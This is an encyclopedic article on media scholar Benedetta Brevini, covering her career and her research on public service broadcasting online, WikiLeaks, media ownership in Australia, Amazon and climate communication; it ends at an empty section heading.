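# Benedetta Brevini: her career and research, from media policy to artificial intelligence

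## Education, journalism and academic posts

Benedetta Brevini is an Italian media scholar and associate professor of political economy of communication at the University of Sydney. This field is the study of who owns, controls, pays for and profits from media and communication systems, and how this shapes power in society. She trained in law and worked as a journalist before becoming an academic. Her early research was on public service broadcasting, which is radio and television with a legal duty to serve the public, such as Britain's BBC or Italy's RAI. She later wrote about WikiLeaks, media ownership and climate communication, and since about 2020 she has concentrated on the environmental harms of artificial intelligence.

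Most of the public record of her career consists of short author notes on university, publisher and conference pages. Many of these notes share whole sentences, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. Few are dated, but the books they list usually show roughly when they were written. The fullest account of her early years is an interview she gave to the website Synchronicity Group in March 2013. It conflicts with later biographies about where she took her master's degree in law and where she worked for the business news channel CNBC.

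### Law and journalism

Brevini studied law in Modena, in northern Italy. She told the interviewer that she chose the subject because of Mani pulite ("clean hands"), the investigation that sent leading Italian politicians and business people to jail for corruption in the 1990s. She recalled that everybody wanted to be a judge then because a new future for the country seemed possible. She later became more interested in media regulation, and she wrote her thesis on RAI and on public service broadcasting in the United States.

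According to the interview, that thesis was for an LLM (a Master of Laws), which she took at Modena after her bachelor's degree. A later online biography places only the first degree at Modena and the LLM at the London School of Economics (LSE), along with a Master of Science for which she studied communication policy and regulation. LSE's page *Professor Benedetta Brevini* lists her as a visiting fellow and does not mention any studies there. She may have taken a master's degree in law at both universities. If she took only one, Modena is more likely, because the interview was with Brevini herself and includes the subject of the thesis.

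Brevini wanted to go straight on to a doctorate. She said Modena offered her unpaid work as an assistant professor but told her to wait another year for the PhD, because the daughter of a famous professor of constitutional law already had the place. She decided to work in journalism in the meantime, to better understand how media ownership and regulation affect each other.

She said her timing was lucky because Rupert Murdoch's satellite broadcaster Sky Italia was about to launch and employers were hiring on ability rather than connections. Her legal training got her a job reporting on companies. The interview dates the launch to 2000, but Sky Italia went on air in 2003, so the chronology here is uncertain. In Milan she began the training scheme of the Ordine dei Giornalisti, the professional body for Italian journalists, and then won a fellowship to work at CNBC in New York. There she also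 worked for *Report*, an Italian investigative television programme, on a series comparing Italian and American media, a subject close to that of her thesis. She also covered campaigns by Hillary Clinton and Eliot Spitzer. Spitzer ran for governor of New York in 2006, which gives an approximate date for her time there.

The online biography that lists an LSE law degree for her also lists jobs at CNBC in Milan, RAI in New York and the Guardian in London. These pairings probably come from matching, in order, the three cities and three employers listed in a stock sentence in her author notes. An earlier version of the sentence, reproduced on the bookseller Alibris's page *Benedetta Brevini*, has the same three cities but only CNBC and RAI, so the order was never a reliable guide to who employed her where. She could have worked for CNBC in both Milan and New York.

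At least some of Brevini's work for the Guardian was commentary she wrote as an academic, although recent notes list the newspaper among the places where she worked as a journalist before joining academia. In 2012 and 2013, when she was already a lecturer in London, she contributed to Comment is Free, the newspaper's opinion section. She told Synchronicity Group that she had enjoyed "finally writing opinion pieces" and hoped to do more, and that she missed making documentaries.

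### From Westminster to Sydney

Brevini took her PhD at the University of Westminster in London. The author notes give neither the year nor the title of the thesis. She was still reporting in New York in about 2006, and she had the degree by 2012, when contributor notes on her appeared in Lowe and Steemers (2012), *Regaining the Initiative for Public Service Media*, a collection of research on public broadcasters. According to those notes, her doctoral research compared policy in five European countries, focusing on how broadcasters had carried the public service ethos over to online media. Two journal articles on that theme, from 2009 and 2010, probably date from her doctoral years. They are listed in *Appendix 1*, a list of literature on the website of the *International Journal of Communication*. The research became a book, *Public Service Broadcasting Online*, in September 2013.

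Brevini's first known academic post was at Brunel University in London, where the 2012 collection lists her as Lecturer in Media Policy and Public Affairs. By February 2013, when she published *The seven capital sins of corporate-owned media*, a blog post for LSE, she was a lecturer in media policy at City University London. Later notes tend to name City before Brunel, but the dated evidence puts Brunel first. *Political economy of new media*, a University of Sydney page for prospective research students, describes both posts as tenured (permanent). Neither has a public start date. Her time at City must have been short, because she left for Australia in 2013.

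Brevini joined the University of Sydney's Media and Communications department (MECO) in 2013, according to Sydney University Press' *MECO timeline*. She was still teaching at City in March, so she moved later that year. The timeline belongs to *Inside Stories* (Mrva-Montoya, O'Byrne and Walker, 2024), an anniversary book about the department. Its editors acknowledge uneven coverage in the journalistic chapters, but the department is a good source for its own staff's start dates. The book also lists photographs of Brevini from March 2015, at a colleague's farewell party, and from 2022, in a chapter on research students.

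MECO was a young department. Catharine Lumby, a journalist with a new doctorate, designed its first degree in 1999. In her foreword to the book, she recalls that research universities were then suspicious of media degrees, while media companies doubted their value. The programme tried to satisfy both by teaching professional skills together with critical thinking. Brevini had experience of both journalism and research, having worked in newsrooms and written a doctorate on media policy.

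Brevini started in Sydney as a lecturer, according to a note reproduced by Alibris. Her openDemocracy author page describes her as a senior lecturer by the time she was editing *Carbon Capitalism and Communication*, a collection published in 2017. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, also listed her as a senior lecturer when that book was out and her next was due in 2018. She had become an associate professor by about 2020, the year her book about Amazon came out. LoveReading's page *Books By Benedetta Brevini, Lukasz Swiatek* includes a note on that book that gives her new title.

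### Visiting posts and the title of professor

Alongside the Sydney post, Brevini has held visiting positions at several other institutions. The University of Sydney lists three:

- the Centre for Law, Justice and Journalism at City, her former employer
- WZB, a social science research centre in Berlin
- the Centre for Media, Data and Society at the Central European University in Budapest.

The Budapest centre announced her fellowship in April 2021. The other two have no public dates.

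LSE lists her as a Visiting Senior Fellow in its media and communications department, and the European Journalism Observatory, a network of institutes that study the news industry, gives the same title. Neither page gives a starting year. More recent notes omit LSE and name New York University (NYU), where she is a visiting professor at the Institute for Public Knowledge. The earliest roughly dated evidence of that title is the abstract of her talk *Much more than data centres' energy demands*, which she wrote shortly before the COP29 climate summit of November 2024. She may have been connected with NYU earlier, since a biography with references from early 2023 lists a visiting fellowship there.

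These visiting posts may have contributed to confusion about her rank. LSE's page calls her "Professor Benedetta Brevini" in its heading, and PublicSpaces, on its page *Benedetta Brevini*, introduced her as "Professor at University of Sydney" for its 2025 conference, but the text below describes her in both cases as an associate professor, which in Australia is the rank below full professor. "Professor" is accurate for her visiting post at NYU, and many people use it loosely for anyone whose title includes the word. There is no evidence that Sydney has promoted her to full professor.

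Brevini's 2026 journal article *Between Power and Nature* raises the question of whether she has changed employer. "New York University" is the only affiliation under her name, but the author note at the end lists her as associate professor at Sydney and visiting professor at NYU. The note is the better guide, because it distinguishes the two posts and visiting academics often publish under their host's name. She may also have been moving and the note was out of date, though nothing else suggests this.

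She is not on *IPK Scholars*, an undated list from NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge that includes visiting scholars from other universities. Her visit may have ended before the institute last updated the list, but the institute also lists some of its people on other pages, and websites of this kind are often out of date. On the evidence so far, her permanent post is still at Sydney, and her status at NYU after the article appeared is uncertain.

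### The political economy of communication

Her job title at Sydney refers to political economy, which is a tradition of research as well as a subject. It began as the study of how societies produce, distribute, exchange and consume wealth, and how this affects people's welfare. In Brevini's account, it became a critique of capitalism when it took in Karl Marx's analysis of class and his historical materialism, the view that the way a society organises production shapes its politics and ideas. This distinguishes it from economics in the narrower sense. An economist looking at a merger of two television companies might ask how it would affect costs and advertising prices. A political economist would also ask this, but would be mainly interested in who gains power from the merger and whether the result is fair.

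Brevini draws on a few authors to define the political economy of communication. Vincent Mosco wrote in his 1996 textbook, *The Political Economy of Communication*, that political economy looks at "the wider totality of capitalist social relations". Peter Golding and Graham Murdock argued that researchers should go beyond technical issues to moral questions of justice, equality and the public good. Jonathan Hardy added in 2014 that the approach studies how people challenge power relations as well as how they sustain them, which allows researchers to propose reforms. Brevini and Murdock edited *Carbon Capitalism and Communication* together.

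Brevini's 2026 article phrases her four areas of inquiry for the AI industry, but they apply just as well to a broadcaster. A hypothetical example is a family that owns both a television channel and a company that builds motorways.

- **Ownership:** Who controls the channel, and do the same few people control its competitors?
- **The state:** The government that regulates the channel also awards road contracts, so the family has a reason not to annoy ministers.
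- **Labour:** Reporters on short contracts may notice that colleagues who look into road building do not get renewed.
- **Legitimacy:** If the channel always presents new motorways as progress, viewers may come to see the family's position as natural and deserved.

Under these conditions, a report on an overpriced motorway might never air, even if nobody forbids it. A researcher who studies media content can show how the channel covers roads, but will have trouble explaining why no one made a particular report. To explain that, the researcher has to look at the company, its contracts and the rules it works under, as this approach does.

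Ownership does not decide everything. Some owners leave their newsrooms alone, some countries protect editors by law, and a scandal can attract a large audience. Knowing who owns a channel gives a researcher a reason to suspect influence, but proving it takes more evidence. Researchers can get this by comparing countries with different laws and owners, as Brevini did in her doctorate.

In 2013, Brevini told Synchronicity Group that Italian newspapers could not distinguish between having a political opinion and supporting their owners, and that their writers were in marketing rather than journalism. She thought British tabloids, however ruthless, had more ethics. She had worked as a journalist herself, but she named no newspaper, owner or story, so her remarks are better evidence of her opinion than of how Italian papers behave.

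The University of Sydney and The Conversation carry the same summary of her research, which divides it into three strands. In the first, she compares media policy and media reform across countries and examines how political and corporate power helps or blocks media that work in the public interest. In the second, she treats the internet as the site of a struggle between openness and closure, and between surveillance and freedom. The third covers communication systems and climate change. The summary was written in 2018 or earlier and does not mention artificial intelligence. Sydney was still using it after her book on AI and the environment came out in 2021, although the university had changed its list of her books by then.

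## Public service broadcasting online, WikiLeaks and media reform, to 2013

Brevini's first book as sole author, *Public Service Broadcasting Online* (2013), is about a dispute that began in the late 1990s, when European public broadcasters started to build websites. They used public money that had until then paid for radio and television, and most of the online content was free. Newspapers and commercial broadcasters, which were trying to sell subscriptions and advertising online, objected that the state was funding a competitor.

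The broadcasters' supporters answer that a service with a duty to reach everyone has to go where its audience goes. The Danish media scholar Bondebjerg (2016), in *PSB 3.0*, argues that limits on online work could seriously undermine this principle of universality. The publishers worry that readers will not pay for news they can get free. News Media Europe (2026), a lobby group for commercial publishers, cites a 2023 survey of Danes who did not subscribe to any news service, in which 48% gave free alternatives, including the public broadcaster DR, as their main reason. But the survey counted DR together with every other free source, so we cannot tell from it how many people would start paying if DR closed its site.

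### The rules on state aid

European Union law generally forbids governments from giving companies money that distorts competition between member states, but public broadcasting has a partial exception. A protocol to the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam links public broadcasting to "the democratic, social and cultural needs of each society" and allows governments to fund it as long as the money does not affect competition to an extent contrary to the common interest. Each government decides its broadcaster's purpose (the "remit"), while the European Commission checks the funding and hears complaints from rivals.

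The protocol left open whether a website counted as broadcasting. In 2001 the Commission cautiously accepted that a remit might include services other than programmes, such as online information. The European Parliament went further in 2004, calling it crucial for public broadcasters to develop new media services. Brevini found a continuing tension between the Parliament, which backed expansion without limits, and the Commission and the Council of Ministers, which were more guarded. According to Bondebjerg, who draws on her account, the Commission used a case about the BBC to set three conditions for online services:

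- They must be closely linked to the broadcaster's core work offline.
- They must be distinct from what commercial companies provide, and complement it.
- The broadcaster must announce them in advance, so that competitors can respond and adjust.

The second condition is the most restrictive. Read strictly, it would keep public broadcasters out of online news, because newspapers already provide it. Yet commercial channels also broadcast television news, and few people think the BBC should therefore stop broadcasting it.

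In July 2009 the Commission issued new guidance, the Broadcasting Communication, telling governments to assess how any significant new service would affect the market, including whether similar services already existed. This is called an ex ante test because it comes before the launch. The test was controversial in Brevini's field because it gave commercial rivals a formal say in what a public broadcaster could offer.

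### Five countries and one standard

Brevini opened the book with the BBC's announcement in January 2011 that it would cut its online budget by 25% by 2013, with the loss of 360 jobs, and close half of its 400 internet domains. She then asked what policies governments and broadcasters had adopted for the internet, what had shaped them, and how far the public service ethos had carried over. When she began, there was almost no research of this kind. The Norwegian scholar Hallvard Moe had since compared Norway, Germany and the UK, but southern Europe was still largely missing from the research.

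She chose five countries that had all recently changed their rules:

- **Denmark** introduced a "public value test" for new DR services in 2011. It was the first country to adapt its system to the Commission's new guidance.
- **France** passed a law in March 2009 to take advertising off its public channels, a reform that President Nicolas Sarkozy had championed.
- **Spain** followed the French example and phased out advertising on its public broadcaster, RTVE.
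- **Italy** adopted a new charter for RAI.
- **The UK** gave the BBC a new Charter and Agreement, the documents that set out its purposes and duties, and with them new policies for its online services.

The French and Spanish reforms concerned funding rather than websites, but they matter to the dispute because a broadcaster without advertising takes less income from its commercial rivals and depends more on the government of the day.

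Brevini tested three explanations for what the broadcasters did online, devoting a chapter to each: national history, politics and culture; the influence of the EU; and pressure from commercial competitors.

She also needed a standard for judging the policies. Brevini (2013), in *A Normative Framework for PSB Online*, the book's fourth chapter, calls this standard PSB 2.0. It is normative, meaning that it sets out what public broadcasters should do online, and she derived it from theories of democracy. It revises older obligations, which include universal coverage, varied and good-quality programmes, attention to minorities, local and national content, and impartial journalism. The internet added the chance for audiences to take part. Universal coverage, for example, once meant building enough transmitters, but online it might mean a site that works on a cheap phone and does not require a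 subscription.

Under PSB 2.0, a researcher can conclude that a broadcaster is failing its public by staying offline, even though the same broadcaster does no harm to the market and so raises no problem under the Commission's test.

### What she found

Brevini concluded that the broadcasters behaved online much as they did on air, each carrying over an ethos that came from its own history and institutions. A 2010 article, *Towards PSB 2.0?*, had already compared three of them. The BBC was the reference point for public service on the internet, while RAI and RTVE were developing new services but had been slower to use the medium's possibilities, especially for news. She argued that policymakers needed new tools to bring the public service ethos online.

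The difference between the BBC and RAI seems to have lasted. The 2025 Danish-language policy brief *Public service medier i platformenes tidsalder* compares five countries, including Italy, Denmark and the UK, using company documents and interviews with managers. DR and the BBC were concentrating on online services while keeping their channels, but RAI still relied on broadcast television and was changing slowly.

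National history is the most convincing of the three explanations for differences like this one. EU rules applied to all five countries, so they alone cannot explain why the BBC was ahead. They better explain why several governments tightened their rules at about the same time. The effect of commercial pressure is harder to separate from the other causes, since rivals complain most about the broadcasters that do best online. The comparison can make an explanation plausible, but it cannot measure how much each cause contributed, because it covers only five countries and the causes overlap.

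### The BBC as a case

*Changing Regimes of Regulation* (Lunt, Livingstone and Brevini, 2012) examined two reviews of public service television by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which Parliament set up in 2003.

In the first review, in 2004, Ofcom defined public service broadcasting by its purposes, such as informing people and supporting culture. Earlier definitions had described what the existing broadcasters did. Under the new definition, any company could in principle provide public service content, and so could ask for public money to do it. Ofcom then proposed a "Public Service Publisher" to commission digital and online content from competing suppliers, excluding the BBC. The BBC's supporters feared that the money would come out of the licence fee, the charge on households that funds the corporation. They worried that the BBC, with less to spend on new platforms, would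 be confined to traditional television while others built the digital services.

The BBC responded with *Building Public Value*, in which it restated its principles and accepted that it had to be more open about how it was run. The new charter settlement kept the BBC at the centre of the system but required it to show the public value of its services, and Ofcom would assess the market impact of new ones. The licence fee rose to pay for the switch to digital television. This put the BBC at the forefront of digitisation but also let the government direct part of its spending.

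The iPlayer, which lets people watch BBC programmes online after broadcast, went through this kind of scrutiny. Its potential effect on the market caused much controversy, and the BBC had to limit which programmes it offered and for how long. Supporters of the scrutiny can point out that the iPlayer still became a success. Critics can point out that viewers got less than the BBC could have given them, in order to protect companies that might have offered something similar.

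By Ofcom's second review, in 2008, the main public service broadcasters had lost 17% of their market share since the first, and the commercial ones were cutting back on regional and children's programmes. Ofcom's research showed that audiences still valued public service television highly, although Ofcom had expected them to lose interest as they moved online. Lunt and his co-authors thought some of this research was badly designed. In their view, Ofcom confused what people like to watch with what they think society should have when it asked them to rank the five genres they considered most valuable. Someone who never watches religious programmes, for example, may still want them to exist.

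Lunt and colleagues concluded that the decade's debates had reduced the BBC's autonomy, even though the more radical proposals led to little change. They advised public broadcasters to do their own audience research, criticise the regulator's research, and argue in public about what they are for, rather than simply defend their old position.

### Reception and later research

Karen Donders reviewed Brevini's book for the *International Journal of Digital Television*. She praised its breadth and how it tied online activity to each broadcaster's history, but warned that it might frustrate scholars looking for "the 'nitty-gritty' details of legal arrangements". This is a limitation in a book about state aid, where a dispute can depend on the wording of a footnote.

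Bondebjerg accepts Brevini's view that public broadcasters have adapted to earlier upheavals and can do so again. But he suggests that PSB 2.0 may be her name for the EU's compromise between public value and commercial limits, and calls for a "PSB 3.0" with more freedom. In her own chapter, PSB 2.0 is the standard for judging such compromises, so their views are closer than his title implies. He also points out that Netflix offers one platform across Europe, while public broadcasters still work country by country. This objection is harder to answer, because a comparison of national policies can miss such a competitor.

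Research has since moved in the same direction. In *Public Service Media and the Internet*, D'Arma, Barclay and Horowitz (2024) reviewed 111 articles and chapters from 2000 to 2021. Early studies examined whether broadcasters should be online at all. The largest group, mostly from the 2010s, looked at audience participation and often found it disappointing. Staff kept control of projects that were supposed to be shared, and some broadcasters used Twitter mainly for promotion. Brevini had hoped that the internet would let broadcasters renew their democratic role through participation, and these findings suggest that this was harder than she expected. More recent work examines broadcasters' dependence on platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, and whether personalised recommendations are compatible with a service meant for everyone. The review does not discuss Brevini's work, but it left out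 most books and studies of government policy, so the omission is weak evidence about her influence.

The legal dispute is also still open. The 2009 guidance mentions online text only in a footnote, and News Media Europe wants the Commission to exclude written news unless it accompanies a specific programme. A complaint about DR's online activities dates from 2021. Henni and Paquette's *Groupe TF1 : la plainte devant la Commission européenne visant France Télévisions allégée* (2026) reports that the French commercial broadcaster TF1 has scaled back the complaint it filed against France Télévisions in January 2024. On 30 November 2026 the Commission concluded that its rules had generally worked well but might need updating for streaming, according to The Brussels Times' *EU rethinks public broadcaster funding rules amid streaming era challenges* (2026). One possible change is to clarify the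 remit, so the Commission may soon give a new answer to the question Brevini studied.

### Beyond WikiLeaks

In March 2013, six months before the broadcasting book, Brevini published *Beyond WikiLeaks*, a collection she edited with Arne Hintz and Patrick McCurdy. In 2010 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents online, had released US military records from Afghanistan and Iraq and then, together with newspapers including the Guardian, begun to publish about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. According to Brevini's interview with Synchronicity Group, the book's contributors debated whether WikiLeaks had changed journalism for good.

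Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, saw WikiLeaks as part of a "networked fourth estate", in which newspapers and looser online groups both keep watch on governments. He thought WikiLeaks deserved the same legal protection as the press. Geert Lovink and Patrice Riemens were more critical, partly because WikiLeaks demanded openness from others but was itself secretive and depended heavily on its founder, Julian Assange. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman wrote about Anonymous, the hacker movement whose members attacked payment companies' websites in support of WikiLeaks.

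Brevini wrote her chapter, "Following the Money: WikiLeaks and the Political Economy of Disclosure", with Graham Murdock. He had argued in 2005 that public broadcasters should be at the centre of a "digital commons", a network of public and civic institutions that would keep culture and information free for everyone to use. The chapter's title points to the practical question of who pays for leaking and who can stop the payments.

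In December 2010, days after the first cables appeared, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks on its servers, and another company stopped directing visitors to the WikiLeaks web address. PayPal, Mastercard and Visa then stopped handling donations. No court had ordered any of them to do so, although American politicians had called for action against WikiLeaks.

Losing its hosting did WikiLeaks limited damage, because it moved to other servers and supporters put up hundreds of copies of the site. Payment services were much harder to replace because so few companies provide them. In October 2011 WikiLeaks suspended publishing to concentrate on raising money, and said the blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue.

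For a political economist, this is a problem of ownership. A publisher can have every legal right to publish and still depend on companies that are free to refuse its business. A government that could not get a court to ban a publication may not need to if those companies prefer to avoid trouble. Amazon, the subject of a later book by Brevini, said it acted because WikiLeaks did not own the rights to the documents and might be putting people at risk. These concerns were not absurd, and companies need to be able to turn some customers away. But Amazon decided alone, under its own terms of service, and WikiLeaks had no hearing before the decision took effect.

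Courts could still help afterwards. In April 2013, a month after the book came out, Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that Visa's local partner had broken its contract by cutting off donations to WikiLeaks. By then the blockade had deprived the small publisher of most of its income for more than two years.

### Media reform after Leveson

While finishing both books, Brevini also campaigned as a member of the Media Reform Coalition, a British alliance of academics and campaign groups formed in 2011. That year the government set up the Leveson inquiry into the press, after it emerged that the News of the World, a tabloid in Rupert Murdoch's group, had hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl. In his November 2012 report, Lord Justice Leveson recommended that newspapers set up an independent regulator, with a law to ensure that it met certain standards.

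The coalition lobbied Parliament to approve new rules. Brevini told Synchronicity Group that she really believed in the campaign, which she described as "trying to make the media better". She confirmed in the interview that she was a member of the coalition, but there is no public record of how much of the lobbying she did herself.

The campaign had mixed results. In March 2013 the main parties agreed on a royal charter, a formal document issued by the monarch, under which a new body would check and recognise press regulators. Most national newspapers refused to take part. In 2014, after Brevini had left for Sydney, they launched their own regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which has never sought recognition under the charter.

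## Media ownership and climate communication in Australia, from 2014

In Australia, Brevini found newspaper ownership even more concentrated than in Britain, where she had campaigned on the issue. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp had almost 30% of the British newspaper market at the time of the Leveson inquiry and, by her later estimate, about twice that share in Australia. In March 2014 she published an article titled "Australia swims against the tide of democratic media reform". Over the next ten years she wrote about the power of News Corp and Amazon. She also wrote about how the media cover climate change and how media technology makes it worse.

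### Measuring who owns the media

In April 2021 GetUp, an Australian campaign group, released a report on media ownership that it had commissioned from Brevini and Michael Ward. Ward was a doctoral student at Sydney and a former senior executive of the ABC, Australia's main public broadcaster. GetUp's members paid for the research.

The obvious way to compare newspapers is by the number of copies they distribute. But News Corp stopped giving those figures to the industry's auditor in late 2017, and its rival Fairfax followed the next year. Brevini and Ward, in *Who Controls Our Media*, therefore relied on surveys of readership, together with company revenues and broadcast ratings. They concentrated on 2012, 2018 and 2020, and their main figures were:

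- **Newspapers:** News Corp had 59% of the readership of national and big-city papers. Nine Entertainment, which had taken over Fairfax, had 23%.
- **Television:** News Corp earned 40% of all revenue from advertising and subscriptions, almost twice Nine's share, because it owned the pay-television company Foxtel.
- **Radio:** News Corp, Nine and Southern Cross Media, with their associated companies, controlled almost 90% of big-city licences.

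The television figure is now out of date, because News Corp sold Foxtel in 2025.

The 59% was a share of readers, but The Wire, an Australian radio programme, reported it as a share of press outlets. KVIA, an American television station, used a different measure and put News Corp's share of big-city newspaper titles at two-thirds. News Corp is far ahead on all of these measures. The trend is less certain because Brevini and Ward's readership data starts in 2012, so their figure of 25% for the company's share in 1984 may measure something else.

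According to the University of Sydney's *Australia’s media concentration ranked second-worst in world*, a later international study found that four companies controlled 84% of the Australian newspaper market, up from 78% in 2019. Of the 15 markets in the study, only Brazil's was more concentrated.

Brevini and Ward went further, claiming that News Corp's misinformation had held back Australian climate policy and that this "would not have been possible in a more diverse media landscape". They cited a 2020 study by Wendy Bacon and Arunn Jegan of 8,612 items about climate change in four News Corp papers, which found that 45% of the coverage and 65% of the opinion pieces expressed scepticism about climate science. This is good evidence of what the papers printed, but it does not establish how the coverage affected what readers believed or what politicians did. Climate denial has also flourished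 in the United States, which has many more media owners than Australia.

### The Senate inquiry

The Australian Senate had opened an inquiry into media diversity in November 2020. More than 500,000 people had signed a petition by Kevin Rudd, a former Labor prime minister, calling for a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, into News Corp's influence. GetUp timed its report for the day before a hearing on 12 April 2021, where Malcolm Turnbull, another former prime minister, gave evidence. The New Daily's *Alarming News Corp ownership stats revealed* (2021) covered both the report and the hearing, and quoted Brevini as saying that Australia was "in a media emergency". The report gave campaigners and journalists figures to use on the day of the hearing, but its effect on the senators is unclear.

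Brevini and Ward wanted the media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), to be able to demand information about ownership and revenue. They also wanted Parliament to limit ownership again. Until 2017, a "two out of three" rule had prevented any company from controlling a newspaper, a television station and a radio station in the same area. Their other proposals included a public register of politicians' meetings with media owners, subsidies for local news and more money for the ABC. Ward's former job gives critics a reason to discount the proposal for ABC funding, though Brevini had defended public broadcasting since her doctorate.

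In December 2021 the committee's majority recommended a judicial inquiry with the powers of a royal commission, according to the Australian Greens' *Senate committee backs judicial inquiry into media regulation in Australia*. The committee's chair was a Green. Its deputy chair, Bragg (2021), dismissed the findings as "a shameless political stunt" in *Statement on the Senate Report into Media Diversity*. His party, the Liberals, was in government, so the recommendation had little chance of being adopted. In *Diversity deferred, again?*, the journalist Margaret Simons (2021) described the committee's work as part of a twelve-year series of inquiries and wrote that only action was lacking.

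Australians can now get some of the information that Brevini and Ward found hard to obtain. ACMA's *Indicator 1 news outlet controllers*, updated in May 2026, shows who owns and controls professional news outlets.

### News Corp's influence

Brevini and Ward wrote about the company again with Graham Murdock, who had also written about WikiLeaks with Brevini. *News Corp: Empire of Influence* (Murdock, Brevini and Ward, 2024) describes the company's expansion in print, television and film, the crises that forced it to sell or withdraw from businesses, and its mixed record online. They open by asking whether the empire is in decline.

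The company's income alone is not enough to answer this question, because the book also covers political influence. Murdock and colleagues examine Murdoch's close relations with prime ministers and presidents and his use of news outlets to build and destroy political reputations. They also argue that his tabloids have consistently promoted right-wing populism.

Evidence of this kind of influence comes mostly from politicians. The GetUp report quotes John Major, the former British prime minister, who told the Leveson inquiry that Murdoch had asked him in February 1997 to change his policies on Europe and had said his papers would not support the Conservatives otherwise. Murdoch had told the same inquiry that he never asked a prime minister for anything. According to The Wire, Turnbull told the Australian senators that Murdoch had acknowledged a campaign by his papers to remove Turnbull from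 office.

Major and Turnbull both lost power, which gives them a reason to blame the press. Labour was also far ahead in the polls before the 1997 election, so Murdoch's papers probably did not decide it. But a newspaper owner still has influence if politicians think he might decide elections and, to be safe, change their policies or avoid regulating him.

### Amazon as a digital lord

In 2020, before the GetUp report, Brevini published *Amazon: Understanding a Global Communication Giant* with Lukasz Swiatek, who lectures in media at the University of New South Wales. They argue that people wrongly think of Amazon as mainly a shop. It also sells its own and other companies' media, and its online services give it a large influence on global communication. In 2010, for example, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks' site.

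In the conclusion, which she wrote alone, Brevini described Amazon as a "Digital Lord" that had built a "Digital Estate" in 25 years. She compared its customers to serfs who give up their privacy to use what the lord provides. The idea was already in circulation, and *The Neofeudalising Tendency of Communicative Capitalism* traces it back at least to 2013, when the security expert Bruce Schneier called the big technology companies feudal lords and their users "vassals, peasants, and serfs".

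The analogy works best for businesses that sell through Amazon. A small company might sell most of its kettles there. Amazon sets the fees, decides how high the kettles appear in search results and can see every sale. It may also sell its own kettle, and it judges the dispute if a customer complains. A medieval lord similarly owned the land, took a share of what the peasants produced and ran the local court. Calling Amazon a dominant retailer would leave out this power to make and enforce rules for other businesses.

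But the kettle company is free to leave, even if leaving would ruin it. Lords took their share from peasants under threat of violence, backed by law and tradition. Many Marxists see this as the basic difference between feudalism and capitalism, since under capitalism people work for others because they need the money. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), thinks the line is less clear because capitalism has always relied on dispossession. In his view, a company could take things by force and still be capitalist.

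Morozov also objects that Amazon does not behave like a landlord living off rent. It spent $42.7 billion on research and development in 2020 and employed more than a million people. A lord had little reason to make his peasants more productive, whereas a capitalist must keep investing to stay ahead of competitors. He accepts that technology companies lock in their users and buy challengers, but he thinks ordinary capitalism explains this too. He adds that feudal language suggests a weak state, when the American government did much to build the industry.

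The French economist Cédric Durand, whom Morozov criticizes, responds to the point about spending by arguing that technology companies increasingly invest in capturing value that others produce. Amazon's total spending does not show whether this is true of Amazon, because it could include both faster warehouses, which are productive investments, and software that makes it hard for sellers to leave, which is closer to what Durand has in mind.

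This debate is mostly about a stronger claim than Brevini's. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, wrote in the Taipei Times (2025) that platforms own "fiefs that have replaced markets". *Contextualizing Amazon’s Growing Empire* quotes Brevini as saying that Amazon was thriving "under the current organization of capitalism", which favours concentration when regulation is missing. She did not say that capitalism was over, so her explanation of Amazon's growth is close to Morozov's. The feudal language mainly describes what it is like to depend on the company.

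In her 2026 article, Brevini stretches the term "Digital Lords" to cover Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI has long relied on other companies' data centres, so in feudal terms it is a tenant as well as a lord.

### Climate coverage and the Carmichael mine

Brevini began publishing on climate change before she wrote about Amazon. *Carbon Capitalism and Communication* (Brevini and Murdock, 2017) brought together academics and campaigners, five of whom Brevini interviewed. They included the climate scientist Michael Mann and Alan Rusbridger, who had run a campaign to keep fossil fuels in the ground as editor of the Guardian.

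In *Communication and Carbon Capitalism*, an article for the publisher Palgrave, Murdock described three ways in which communication systems affect the climate. People use the media to argue about what to do about climate change. The media also depend on advertising, which encourages people to buy more. Their equipment uses up scarce materials and energy and ends up as waste.

Brevini's own research chapter, written with the anthropologist Terry Woronov, examined how supporters of the Carmichael mine made their case to the public. Adani, an Indian company, planned to open the huge coal mine in central Queensland. Brevini and Woronov summarised the study in an October 2017 article in The Conversation, *Adani's post-truth push for the Carmichael mine*.

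Brevini and Woronov mostly studied statements by politicians, in parliament and elsewhere, rather than Adani's own advertising. They looked for signs of "truthiness", the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for claims that feel true whatever the facts, and identified three techniques. One was to appeal to emotion, as when Tony Abbott, then prime minister, said that coal was "good for humanity". Another was to cast doubt on facts or invent them. The third was to smear opponents. One member of parliament described legal action against the mine as "ecoterrorism", although Brevini and Woronov found nothing to link such accusations to illegal acts. They concluded that these techniques reinforced one another and made the mine seem inevitable.

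Their best example is the number of jobs. Supporters repeatedly promised 10,000, but the economist who had prepared Adani's own assessment admitted in court that the mine would create an average of 1,464, including indirect jobs. Some politicians said "up to" 10,000, and a maximum can be higher than an average, but the gap is still very large.

"Clean coal" is a similar case. The Australia Institute, a think tank, cited estimates that Carmichael coal would be 26% ash, more than twice the average for Australian coal burned in power stations.

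The wider conclusion is less secure because Brevini and Woronov do not explain in their summary how they chose the statements, so readers cannot tell how typical they were. They wrote that "virtually every mine supporter" had repeated the figure of 10,000, which would take a systematic count to confirm. They also did not apply the same test to the mine's opponents. The study is convincing about particular false claims but does not measure how far they persuaded people. Adani eventually built a smaller mine with its own money, and it began exporting coal around the end of 2021.

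Brevini edited a second collection, *Climate Change and the Media* (2018), with Justin Lewis of Cardiff University. Lewis had co-edited a 2009 book with the same title and written the chapter on consumerism in *Carbon Capitalism and Communication*.

Her research on climate and on media ownership overlaps on the subject of newsrooms. Murdock and Brevini (2019), in *Communications and the Capitalocene*, pointed out that merging companies often cut specialist and investigative reporters, who are expensive. Nine made 144 people redundant a month after its merger with Fairfax in 2018. With fewer reporters to check claims like the one about 10,000 jobs, public relations companies can place more of their own copy.

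### From coverage to machines

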